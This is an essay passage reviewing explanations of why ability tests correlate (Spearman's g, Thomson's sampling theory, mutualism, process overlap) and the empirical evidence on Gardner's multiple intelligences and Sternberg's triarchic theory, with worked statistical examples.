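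Factor analysis also misses whatever people have in common. Stern (2017), in *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, describes research on how humans learn and research on how they differ as long having been separate. She reports that six-month-old infants can tell a larger quantity from a smaller one if the ratio between them is big enough. If everybody had this sense to the same degree, it would produce no differences in scores and therefore no factor, even if arithmetic were impossible without it. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* cites an older verdict that research dominated by factor analysis "was incapable of producing an explanatory theory of human intelligence". That may be too harsh, but factor loadings do not explain why the tests correlate, and psychologists who accept the same loadings still disagree about the cause.

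For the same reasons, a human general factor sets no limit on machines. Loadings, like the correlations behind them, don't measure how well people do on a test, let alone how high a score could go. They also don't show whether a system with a different design would have to be good at spatial tasks to be good at verbal ones.

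## Explanations of why ability tests correlate

Psychologists have four main explanations for the positive correlations among ability tests (the positive manifold), and only one involves a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes those scores. Factor analysis establishes only psychometric *g*.

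van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the difference with two comparisons. Several cheap thermometers give similar readings because the temperature affects them all. An economic index also summarizes many numbers that tend to move together, but the index does not make any company succeed. The general factor could resemble either the temperature or the index.

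### A single common cause

Spearman came to think of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who defended *g*, looked for a biological cause such as fast or efficient processing in the brain. If some people have faster brains, and speed helps a little on every test, those people will tend to do well on all of them.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from inspection time. In a typical test, a person sees two lines for a fraction of a second and says which is longer. Their inspection time is the shortest exposure at which they are right about 70% of the time. Anderson (2017) reports in *Binet's Error* that inspection time and IQ correlate at around 0.5, with quicker people scoring higher. That is a high correlation for such a simple task, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in IQ. Critics also argue that people may differ in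 how they approach the task as well as in speed.

Anderson thinks that speed explains differences between people of the same age, and that children improve with age because they gain better control over their thinking. Other researchers have proposed working memory or brain size as the common cause. After a century of research, none of these explanations is generally accepted.

### Many small processes

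The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any common cause. His idea, now called sampling theory, is that each test draws on many small mental processes and that different tests share some of them. In the invented example below, the mind has six such processes. People's strengths in the six are unrelated and equally variable, and each test score is the sum of a person's strengths in three of them.

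| Test | Elements it uses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1, 2, 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1, 4, 5 |
| Block rotation | 2, 4, 6 |
| Digit memory | 3, 5, 6 |

Every pair of tests shares exactly one element. The correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes, so all six correlations are 1/√(3 × 3), or 0.33. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 2, which is half of the total variance, although no element contributes to more than two of the four tests.

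Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to simulate test scores with no general factor. He designed ten "tests" that used 145 dice, of which 109 counted toward one test only and 36 counted toward between two and five. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys. The scores still passed Spearman's check for a single general factor, as Thomson had chosen the overlaps to ensure. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability was "a fiction", since he had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones.

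In later versions of his theory, Thomson supposed that each test draws at random on a common pool of elements, which he called bonds. If one test uses 64% of the pool and another uses 25%, their expected correlation is √(0.64 × 0.25), or 0.4. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) concluded that Thomson's theory was statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two give very different accounts of the brain.

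Tredoux (2025) objects in *A gaggle of g's* that 0.4 is also the product of two loadings on *g*, 0.8 and 0.5, the square roots of 0.64 and 0.25. He argues that a pool of interchangeable bonds that can help with any problem is just general intelligence divided into parts. This is a good objection to the later versions, but it does not apply to the original dice, none of which counted toward more than half of the tests.

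Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck also objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although a narrow test would presumably use few processes. Another of their objections was that brain damage should impair many abilities at once if tests share so many processes, whereas some patients have very specific losses, like the opera singer who lost melody but not speech. This objection depends on how widely tests share their elements. In the six-element example, losing element 1 would harm vocabulary and arithmetic but not the other two tests.

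### Abilities that help one another grow

Abilities might also start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops. For instance, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, which improves reasoning, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out the meaning of new words. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, called this mutualism and borrowed an equation for it from biologists who study how species affect one another's numbers:

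dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the current level of one ability, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ is its growth rate.
- Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities. The term aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) makes growth slow down as the ability approaches this limit.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much another ability, xⱼ, helps this one. Σ adds up the help from all the other abilities.

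Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus what the others add to it. Suppose two abilities each have a limit of 10, and each adds 0.5 times its level to the other. Both end at 20, because 20 = 10 + 0.5 × 20. If another person's limit for the first ability is 12 and the second is unchanged, the abilities end at about 22.7 and 21.3, so a higher limit in one ability raises both. If the two limits are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

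Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, under three sets of assumptions.

| Simulation | Limits of the 16 abilities | Help between abilities (M) | Correlations between final abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | Unrelated | None | About 0 |
| Common cause | Correlated at 0.5 | None | About 0.5 |
| Mutualism | Unrelated | 0.05 for every pair | About 0.5 |

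A single general factor described the scores well in both the common-cause and the mutualism simulations. In the mutualism simulation, however, people could score high for different reasons. One person might have an unusually high limit for memory and another for language.

Each ability receives help from 15 others, at a strength of only 0.05 each. The average limit was 3, so by the equation the average ability ends at about 12, and three-quarters of that comes from the other abilities. This is a large effect to attribute to mutual help, because improvement in one ability often carries over only weakly, and only to related ones, as van der Maas and colleagues acknowledged in 2017.

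The mutualism model does not have to produce a strong general factor. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 abilities into four groups. Abilities helped each other strongly within a group and weakly between groups. This gave four correlated factors and a general factor above them, much like the hierarchical models that psychologists fit to real test scores. Without help between groups, the four factors would be independent, and the researchers remark that the model would then resemble Gardner's theory. Real test scores, however, resemble the version in which the groups help each other.

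### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It is a form of sampling theory that gives a special role to executive processes, which control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions or switching between tasks. Many tests need some of these processes, along with others that are useful only for one kind of material, such as words or shapes. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is necessary for every item on every test, so the theory does not include a general ability.

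Process-overlap theory also differs from Thomson's theory in how processes combine. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a person can make up for a weak verbal process with another verbal process, but not for a weak executive process with another executive process. Suppose solving a puzzle requires keeping a rule in mind and ignoring a distraction, and someone has a 50% chance of doing the first and a 90% chance of doing the second. If these chances are independent, they will do both 45% of the time. Even perfect resistance to distraction would raise this only to 50%. A weak executive process therefore lowers scores on many different tests.

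The experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives the theory some support. People did worse on difficult pattern puzzles when the experimenters put an extra load on their executive control, but not when the extra load was on their short-term storage for words or images. This is good evidence that reasoning depends on executive control, because the experimenters changed the load themselves. It does not show that executive processes cause the correlations among all the other tests.

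### Studies of growth and genes

If mutualism is right, people who are strong in one ability should later improve more in others. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fit the data better than a common-cause model did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

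Other researchers doubt that such results show one ability helping another. Suppose two children get the same low vocabulary score, but one of them reasons much better. Since the abilities are correlated, the better reasoner's low score is more likely to be partly due to bad luck. This child's vocabulary score will probably rise more on the next test, even if reasoning does nothing to improve vocabulary.

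In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) examined a recent study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren, which had reported that learning and reasoning improved each other. They could not get the original data, so they simulated scores with the same correlations and fitted five models. In one, better learners appeared to gain more in reasoning later. Genuine effects should have turned negative when they ran that model backward in time, but these stayed positive. Another model showed no effect in either direction, and a model with no direct influence between the two abilities fit the data very well. Sorjonen had previously made a similar criticism of the 2017 study. Mutualism may still be true, but these growth studies are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

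Genetic studies have not settled the question either. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025) combined genetic results for 12 tests in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*. They estimated an average genetic correlation of 0.45 between tests. A genetic correlation measures how far the DNA differences associated with one test are also associated with another. A genetic general factor accounted for an average of 46.8% of the genetic variance in the tests, and removing it lowered the average genetic correlation to −0.07. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) had earlier analyzed seven tests and estimated the general factor's average share at 58.4%, with a range of 9% to 95% across tests.

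The other explanations also predict genetic correlations, so these results are not enough to favor a common cause. Under mutualism, a gene that raises the limit for vocabulary will indirectly improve reasoning too. Under sampling theory, a gene that improves one small process will raise scores on every test that uses it. Mutualism does have some difficulty explaining why tests with higher loadings on *g* tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by assuming that the genetic influences on different abilities were slightly correlated from the start, which brings back a small common cause.

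All four explanations could be partly right. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues proposed a model in which abilities strengthen one another, tests share processes, and a few central abilities, such as working memory, influence many others.

### Weaker correlations at higher ability

Several studies have found that tests correlate less strongly among people with higher IQs, which a simple common-cause theory does not predict. Process overlap theory explains this naturally, since it holds that people with weak executive processes struggle with many tests for the same reason, while people with strong executive processes fail different tests for different reasons.

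The finding is not secure, though. In their 2006 review, van der Maas and colleagues noted that researchers had not replicated it consistently. It can also be an artifact of how researchers choose and test people. If a test is too easy for able people, nearly all of them will score close to the maximum, so their scores will vary too little to correlate much with their scores on other tests. Selecting people for a high total score also weakens the correlations, because someone who qualifies despite a low score on one test must have done very well on others.

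*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* examines whether correlations between ability tests weaken as scores rise over time. Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, a highly selected group, improved on 11 of 12 subtests between 1992 and 2016, but the correlations among the subtests did not weaken, as they had in samples representative of the Austrian population. Even where correlations do weaken, they remain mostly positive, so able people are not a clear example of independent intelligences.

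### Many parts but correlated scores

The first premise of the pluralist argument, that people have no important general ability, could well be true of how the mind works. Sampling, mutualism and process overlap all describe minds with many parts and no general ability, and nobody has ruled them out. But Gardner's theory needs the premise to mean that being good at one thing is no reason to expect someone to be good at another, and the positive manifold contradicts that, whatever its cause.

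The economist William Dickens suggested that independent skills could become correlated because people who are good at any intellectual skill tend to end up in places where they practice all of them, such as demanding schools. On his website, Multiple Intelligences Oasis, Gardner called this "an intriguing hypothesis" and suggested that the opposite might happen, with similar potentials in childhood developing into varied profiles. Both could happen to the same person. A student at a demanding school might improve at everything but most at music, and would then be above average in every subject while having an uneven profile.

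A single scale for people can be useful even if there is no general ability, contrary to what the pluralist argument's second premise would suggest. An economic index is useful even though it does not cause anything it summarizes, and the general factor, which stays nearly the same across varied test batteries, can be useful in the same way.

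## Tests of Gardner's intelligences

Gardner and Walters accepted that a significant correlation between scores on appropriate tests of the different intelligences would count against the intelligences being independent. Most of the dispute since then has been about which tests are appropriate.

A correlation is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, which depends on how many people took the tests. With 200 people, a correlation of about 0.14 is usually significant, although it accounts for only 2% of the variation in scores. Two intelligences that correlated at 0.14 would still be nearly independent, so the size of a correlation matters more than its significance.

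### Visser's test of all eight

In *Beyond g* (2006), Visser, Ashton and Vernon gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general cognitive ability. They included nonverbal tests for most of the intelligences. They also sorted the intelligences by whether they depend on anything besides thinking. The table combines this classification, as Davis and colleagues report it, with the test results.

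| Intelligence | What it depends on | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Thinking | Significant |
| Logical-mathematical | Thinking | Significant |
| Spatial | Thinking | Significant |
| Naturalist | Thinking | Significant |
| Interpersonal | Thinking, possibly also personality | Significant |
| Intrapersonal | Thinking and personality | Significant for only one of the two tests |
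| Musical | Thinking and the senses | Not significant |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | Movement | Not significant |

Scores on the tests all correlated positively, and a factor analysis produced a large general factor. A test of mathematical reasoning and a classification task meant to measure naturalist intelligence had the highest loadings on this factor. The classification task's high loading is surprising because Gardner had added naturalist intelligence to his list as a separate ability. Sorting things into kinds may require much the same reasoning as a puzzle on an IQ test. If so, either naturalist intelligence is not very separate from general reasoning ability, or the task didn't measure the skills a good naturalist uses outdoors.

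The results fit Gardner's theory better for music and movement. With 200 people, a correlation that was not significant must have been below about 0.14, much weaker than the correlations Spearman found between music and school subjects among his 22 music pupils. The results therefore contradict Gardner's claim of independence for at least five of the intelligences, but they are compatible with musical and bodily skill being largely independent of general ability.

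Davis, Gardner and their colleagues concede in their chapter that Visser's results suggest "strong MI claims are not held up empirically", but they add that broader, more natural tasks might give different results.

### The dispute over language and logic

According to Waterhouse, Gardner first responded to the study by saying that the tests correlated only because they all relied on linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. Relying on the same ability can make tests correlate. If skill with language accounts for 20% of the variation in scores on both a music test and a spatial test, and musical and spatial ability are otherwise unrelated, the two tests will correlate at √0.2 × √0.2, or 0.2. For language alone to produce a correlation of 0.5, it would have to account for half of the variation in both tests.

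Visser and her colleagues answered that correlations depend on differences between people, not on whether a test item uses language or reasoning. For example, everyone who takes a spatial test may have to read the instructions, but if they all understand them, reading ability will not affect who scores higher. This is correct in principle, but it does not show that the 200 participants were all equally comfortable with the words in the tests. The nonverbal tests are a better answer to Gardner because they should have reduced any effect of language.

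In his 2026 interview, Gardner accepted that paper-and-pencil tests are fine for language, for logic and mathematics, and perhaps for spatial ability. Scores on tests of these three abilities correlate, so by his own standard the abilities are not independent.

In the same interview he said that any informed psychometrician would concede that strength in one of the three "does not predict strength or weakness" in the others. This is wrong, because a century of test scores shows that people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others, even though psychometricians do treat the three as distinct abilities, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Gardner has acknowledged the pattern. RIOT IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, an article on the website of an IQ-test company, quotes him as writing that almost every test of ability correlates "at least a little bit"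 with other tests.

### Tests closer to Gardner's own

Gardner wants "intelligence-fair" assessments, which *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (Gardner and Moran, 2006) describes as measuring each intelligence in its natural setting. A child might show bodily intelligence by moving and interpersonal intelligence by playing with others. In the 1980s Gardner and his colleagues developed Project Spectrum, a set of activities for assessing preschool children in this way. In one, children play a board game where they roll one die to see how far to move a dinosaur and another to see whether it goes forward or back. In others they sing, or guess which objects will float. Adults watch and rate what the children do.

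These activities are a fairer test of the theory. Waterhouse describes a 2010 study in which Almeida and colleagues gave 294 children Spectrum tasks for six of the intelligences and a conventional battery covering reasoning, memory, and verbal, numerical and spatial aptitude. The researchers found one factor for the conventional tests and another for Gardner's tasks, with no single factor common to both sets of scores.

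This result partly supports both sides. Gardner's tasks seem to measure something that conventional tests miss, as he has always said. But the six intelligences also shared a factor, which they would not if they were independent. Their correlations were all positive but low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.35 and averaging about 0.23. Ratings of young children contain a lot of error, and correcting for it would raise the average to roughly 0.3. That is still weak, and it fits "relatively autonomous" intelligences much better than Visser's results do.

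The ratings could also have made the intelligences look more closely related than they are, because an adult who thinks a child is bright may rate the child highly on everything. The separate factors for the two batteries might also partly reflect the difference between observing children and testing them.

Castejón and colleagues, also in 2010, developed their own measures of the intelligences and compared several models of how the intelligences might be related. None fit the scores entirely well. The best model treated the intelligences as correlated but partly distinct, and the researchers concluded that the intelligences were not truly independent.

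The best evidence for Gardner's theory is a 1996 study by Plucker, Callahan and Tomchin, which, according to Waterhouse, found independent linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial scales. However, the study used varimax rotation, a method in factor analysis that keeps the factors uncorrelated whatever the data. In the earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests, varimax would produce two uncorrelated factors even though every verbal test correlated at 0.4 with every spatial test. Each verbal test would have a loading of 0.89 on one factor and 0.22 on the other, and the spatial tests would have the reverse. The study is therefore evidence that the three abilities are distinct, but not that they are independent.

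### The missing standard tests

Each of these teams had to choose or invent its own measures, because there are no standard tests of Gardner's intelligences. As Waterhouse says, this makes the results hard to compare or combine. Davis and colleagues also write that without agreed measures the theory's validity "will continue to be elusive".

Schools have used questionnaires instead. According to Waterhouse, about 1,000 schools used the Teele Inventory of Multiple Intelligences before an evaluation found its scores too inconsistent for educators to rely on. Thousands of people around the world have filled in another, the MIDAS, which asks them to describe their own abilities. Davis and colleagues point out that people answering such questions mix up what they like with what they are good at, and that few people think they are below average at driving. When Visser also asked her participants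 to rate themselves, their ratings matched their test scores for only some of the intelligences.

Gardner once thought he could settle the question simply by creating a fair test of each intelligence and working out the correlations, as he recalls in *Frequently Asked Questions* (Gardner, 2004). He came to believe that this would be extremely difficult, since each intelligence would need several measures and people would have to be comfortable with all of them. To measure spatial intelligence, for instance, a researcher might have people find their way across unfamiliar ground, play chess, read blueprints and remember how objects were arranged in a room they had just left. He also worried that the tests would create a new set of "losers".

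The worry about labeling children is reasonable, but researchers could have tested volunteers anonymously. Because Gardner chose to stay out of testing, nobody knows which assessments he would consider appropriate for most of the intelligences. He can therefore reject any unfavorable result by saying the tests were the wrong kind.

The alternative assessments Gardner prefers do not test whether the intelligences are independent of one another. Davis and colleagues report that Project Spectrum assessed 15 struggling first-graders in areas ranging from music to mechanical science, and found identifiable strengths in 13 of them. This may have been very useful to their teachers, but nearly every child will be better at some things than at others, even if the abilities are strongly correlated.

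Gardner and Moran's favorite measure was the Explorama, part of a Danish science park, where visitors could try about 50 games involving tasks such as juggling, taking tunes apart and working with robots. They liked that visitors could predict their own profiles and see whether they were right. Researchers could calculate correlations from scores on such games, but a visitor's impression of having uneven talents is not evidence about whether talents are correlated across people.

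Gardner and Moran also suggested that correlations between the intelligences need not count against the theory, because they might reflect people's profiles and show how the intelligences interact. In a "searchlight" profile, a person's intelligences are often about equally strong, while in a "laserlike" profile one or two are much stronger than the rest. But saying that many people have flat profiles, some high and some low, is the same as saying that the intelligences are correlated. And if the theory explains high correlations by flat profiles and low correlations by uneven ones, it no longer predicts either.

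### Synthesis and science

Gardner has described the scientific status of his theory in several ways. In 2004 he placed it between a set of propositions that experiments could test and a mere collection of ideas. He compared it to evolution and plate tectonics, which no single experiment could prove or disprove. He also listed some findings that would cast doubt on it:

- one region of the brain serves more than one intelligence;
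- people who are strong in one intelligence are always impaired in another;
- symbol systems that supposedly belong to different intelligences draw on the same mental processes.

Gardner and Walters had accepted positive correlations as a test in 1993, but these are not on this list. Brain-imaging studies have since reported something close to the first finding. Gardner had allowed that a revised theory might keep some validity even then.

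Gardner and Moran argued in 2006 that synthesis, or organizing other people's findings, is a normal part of science. But in *The "Science" of Human Intelligence*, Gardner (2024) called his theory "a work of synthesis rather than of science". He was responding to a textbook that had dismissed his ideas as having "no objective scientific evidence", and objecting that its idea of how to study the mind was too narrow. By 2026 he was again calling synthesis a kind of science, while saying that no experiment or series of experiments could prove his theory right or wrong.

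Gardner is right that the theory draws on hundreds of empirical studies, and that astronomers and geologists do much of their work without experiments. But theories in those fields make predictions that observations can contradict. The same is true of evolutionary theory, which would be in doubt if biologists kept finding rabbit fossils in rocks older than the first mammals. The independence of the intelligences is a prediction of this kind, and Gardner still sometimes treats it as one. He said in 2026 that he might combine musical and spatial intelligence if he became convinced they were highly correlated. He did not say how high the correlation would have to be, or why the same rule should not apply to language and logic.

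The education writer Carl Hendrick draws a harsher conclusion in *Comfortable Fictions*. He quotes a talk in which Gardner said his way of thinking would remain useful "even if the scientific evidence doesn't support it", and takes this as an admission that the theory may be false. Gardner was speaking hypothetically, about what would follow if his opponents turned out to be more correct, so he was not conceding that they are. The remark does show that he values the theory for more than its accuracy, which is not a recent change. Hendrick notes that the psychologist Jerome Bruner, reviewing Gardner's book in 1983, agreed with Gardner's own description of the intelligences as "at most useful fictions".

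### Citing the theory as a finding

Supporters sometimes point to the theory's success in schools. Davis and colleagues describe a study of 41 schools that had used Gardner's ideas for at least three years. Staff at four-fifths of the schools linked the ideas to better test scores. But a school that adopts a new method may also gain from more enthusiastic teachers, more individual attention or simple novelty, and Waterhouse says the studies have not controlled for these. Davis and colleagues accept that nobody can attribute a school's success strictly to the theory. Even if the lessons worked, that would not show that the intelligences were independent, since explaining a topic in several ways might help pupils whatever the structure of their abilities.

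Few psychologists would dispute Gardner's claim that people have many different abilities, including some that IQ tests ignore, and Visser's results for music and movement support it. His claim that these abilities are independent is less well supported. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*, published in January 2026, describes the theory as still disputed because there is so little evidence for it, and the general factor as now largely undisputed.

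Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the disputed claim when they credit Gardner with observing "poor correlations" among intellectual skills. The low correlations among the Spectrum tasks partly support this claim, but Visser's results are evidence against it for most of the abilities usually called intellectual. Horn would have been a safer authority to cite, since he accepted that human abilities are correlated but still denied that there was a general ability.

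## Tests of Sternberg's triarchic theory

Sternberg's theory is easier to test than Gardner's because Sternberg developed tests of the abilities he thinks IQ tests miss and used them to predict grades and job performance. If creative and practical skills matter as much as he says, adding his tests to conventional ones should improve these predictions.

### Prediction beyond an existing test

A new test has incremental validity if adding it to an older test improves the prediction of some outcome, such as college grades. Researchers check this with regression, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that best predicts the outcome. They run the regression with the older test alone and then with both tests, and compare how much of the variation in grades each regression explains.

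With two tests, the share explained is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' correlations with grades and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose an IQ test correlates with grades at 0.5 and a creativity test does so at 0.4. The IQ test alone explains 0.5², or 25%, of the variation. The gain from adding the creativity test depends on how closely the two tests are related.

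| Correlation between the tests | Weight on IQ test | Weight on creativity test | Explained by both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 41% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 28% | 3 points |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | None |

In the last row, the creativity test still correlates with grades at 0.4, but only because it overlaps with the IQ test. A new test can therefore predict an outcome fairly well without improving on the prediction from IQ scores alone.

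### The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test

The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) has nine multiple-choice subtests and three essays, which Sternberg (2005) describes in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*.

| | Analytical | Creative | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Work out what an invented word means from the paragraph around it | Solve an analogy as though money fell off trees | Choose the best solution to a teenager's everyday problem |
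| Numbers | Continue a number series | Calculate with an invented operation called "flix" | Solve a problem about buying tickets for a ballgame |
| Shapes | Fill in the missing part of a pattern | Find the rule in a series of shapes and apply it to a new shape | Plan a route on a map of an amusement park |
| Essay | Weigh the case for security guards in high schools | Describe the ideal school | Give three solutions to a problem in one's own life |

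The operation "flix" depends on which of two numbers is larger. For example, it might mean adding them if the first is smaller and subtracting if the first is larger, so 2 flix 5 is 7 and 5 flix 2 is 3. This problem is new to the student, but it has one right answer and seems to need much the same reasoning as an IQ test puzzle.

*The Theory of Successful Intelligence as a Basis for Gifted Education* (Sternberg and Grigorenko, 2002) reports results for 199 high school students. Analytical scores correlated at 0.47 with creative scores and 0.41 with practical scores, and creative and practical scores correlated at 0.37. The multiple-choice subtests tended to correlate with each other more strongly than the essays did. Sternberg and Grigorenko thought much of the correlation was due to the format, since some people may be good at multiple-choice questions whatever the subject. When they used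 a statistical model to remove the effects of format and measurement error, the three correlations fell to between −0.07 and 0.06. They concluded that the three abilities were separate and uncorrelated.

The psychologist Nathan Brody disputed this in a 2003 reanalysis, arguing that the STAT largely measured *g*. In *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) as a measure of academic achievement*, Koke and Vernon (2003) pointed out that data Sternberg had helped to collect in 1996 conflicted with his claim that the test was unrelated to general intelligence.

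The correction for format is doubtful. The nine multiple-choice subtests cover words, numbers and shapes, and all three of Sternberg's abilities, so a factor they all share looks much like a general factor. The model may therefore have treated *g* as an effect of the format and removed it, although *g* is what Sternberg's critics said the test measured.

Sternberg answered Brody in the same journal. Elsewhere, he and his colleagues have said that the three abilities need not be independent. According to *Measuring Reasoning about Teaching for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines*, they use the same mental processes and so "should show some correlation", but no particular level is expected. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. When Sternberg and others gave the multiple-choice subtests to 3,278 students in the United States, Finland and Spain, three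 correlated factors fit the scores better than a general factor alone. Sternberg and Grigorenko counted this as support for the theory, just as they had counted the uncorrelated factors in the smaller study, although proponents of *g* would also expect correlated factors.

Chooi, Long and Thompson tested the theory independently and stated their conclusion in the title of their 2014 paper, *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g*. They gave the multiple-choice subtests to 343 students at two universities and collected scores on the SAT or ACT, the standard American college admissions tests. They had college grades for only 126 of the students.

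| | Creative | Practical | SAT or ACT | College grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Creative | | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Practical | | | 0.59 | 0.19 |

These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because average admissions scores at the two universities were nearly 300 points apart, and combining a stronger group with a weaker one makes tests correlate more. But this would not explain why analytical, creative and practical scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.60 on average) than scores for words, numbers and shapes did (0.52). In this sample, the test distinguished traditional verbal, numerical and spatial abilities slightly better than the three abilities Sternberg designed it to measure.

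The results also suggest that the STAT has little incremental validity. Admissions scores correlated at 0.39 with college grades, so they explained 15.2% of the variation. By the formula above, adding the creative score would raise this to about 16.7%, and adding the practical score instead would raise it to 15.5%. Chooi and colleagues found one result more favorable to Sternberg, which was that a model with three separate factors explained 22% of the variation in college grades, compared with 14% for their preferred model, which had only a general factor. However, three predictors will nearly always explain more than one in the sample used to fit them, and 126 students is a small sample.

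### The Rainbow Project

Sternberg accepted that multiple-choice questions measure creative and practical skills poorly. In the Rainbow Project, whose main results appeared in 2006, he and his collaborators added tasks less like those on a conventional test. Sternberg, Bonney and colleagues (2012) summarize the project in *WICS*, an article on college admissions.

For the creative tasks, students wrote stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers", told stories aloud about collages of pictures, and wrote captions for cartoons. Trained judges rated the results. For the practical tasks, students judged possible responses to problems at work, at college and in everyday life. In one short film, a student asks for a letter of recommendation from a professor who clearly does not recognize him.

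The researchers tested 1,013 students at eight four-year colleges, five community colleges and two high schools, and analyzed the results of the 793 college students. They found three factors, but not the three in Sternberg's theory. The creative tasks formed one, the practical tasks another, and all the multiple-choice tests a third, whichever ability they were supposed to measure.

The new measures did much better at prediction. Adding them to the SAT roughly doubled the variation in first-year college grades that could be explained, and adding them to the SAT and high school grades together increased it by about half. These gains would be impressive if they held up in other samples, but doubling the explained variation from 10% to 20%, for example, would still leave most of it unexplained.

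The starting point may have been unusually low because the researchers combined students from very different colleges. An A at a less selective college counted the same as an A at a more selective one, which makes the SAT look like a worse predictor than it would be within a single college. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their results became stronger when they corrected for selectivity, though the correction had its own problems. They could not analyze each college separately because some had too few students. The sample also looks unusual because the SAT added nothing to high school grades in predicting college grades, whereas much larger studies have found that it does.

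The project was also missing a great deal of data by design. The full battery took two to four hours, so the researchers randomly assigned each student only some of its sections. Random assignment prevents the most obvious bias, but the regression then depends on correlations estimated from different groups of students. Sternberg and colleagues later wrote that they would not recommend this design to others. Regression also fits the weights to a particular sample, including its chance patterns, and more measures mean more such patterns to fit. The best check would be to apply the same weights to new students.

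The follow-up at Tufts University, the Kaleidoscope Project, was not a check of this kind. Applicants could write an optional essay, such as a story called "The End of MTV", and admissions officers rated applicants for creative, practical and wise thinking. Rated students did better in their first year than unrated students with similar SAT scores and school grades. But among the rated students, those with higher ratings did not get better grades. That suggests the advantage came from something other than the rated skills, perhaps the motivation to write an extra essay. Higher ratings did predict more involvement in activities outside class, so the essays may have measured something useful that grades do not.

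### Tests of tacit knowledge

Much of Sternberg's research on practical intelligence concerns tacit knowledge, which people need to do well in a job or other setting but which nobody teaches them directly. One test for salespeople describes a store with too many cheap photocopiers that are not selling. The test-taker rates several ways to sell them, and researchers usually score such ratings by comparing them with those of experts. If experts rate a plan 7 out of 9 on average, a person who rates it 6 scores better than one who rates it 2.

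Sternberg says that scores on these tests do not correlate with scores on conventional intelligence tests, but predict job performance at least as well. He suggests that using both kinds of test could roughly double the variation in success that researchers can explain. The arithmetic is right if the two kinds of test are uncorrelated. If each correlated at 0.3 with job performance, either alone would explain 9% of the variation and both together 18%. If they correlated with each other at 0.5, both together would explain only 12%.

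Linda Gottfredson, an American researcher on intelligence and work, attacked these claims in a 2003 article. She argued that a few studies did not establish a general practical intelligence that rivaled *g*, and that Sternberg had disregarded a much larger body of research linking *g* to success at work. Sternberg replied by defending his research program as a whole, which also included studies of teaching, creativity and other cultures. This reasonably defends the wider theory, but studies of teaching cannot show that tacit knowledge predicts job performance as well as *g* does.

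Sternberg's own evidence is mixed on whether practical intelligence is a general ability. Scores on tacit-knowledge tests for academics and for managers correlated at about 0.5, which suggests that they measure something in common. But in a study of 562 people in the military, a test of tacit knowledge for military leaders predicted ratings of their leadership, while a similar test for managers did not. If both tests measured a general practical ability, both should have predicted the ratings. Job-specific knowledge explains the military result better, and it is useful whether or not it is a form of intelligence.

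The lack of correlation with IQ is also less striking than it sounds. People in the same profession have usually passed through similar schools and selection procedures, so their IQs vary less, which weakens any correlation.

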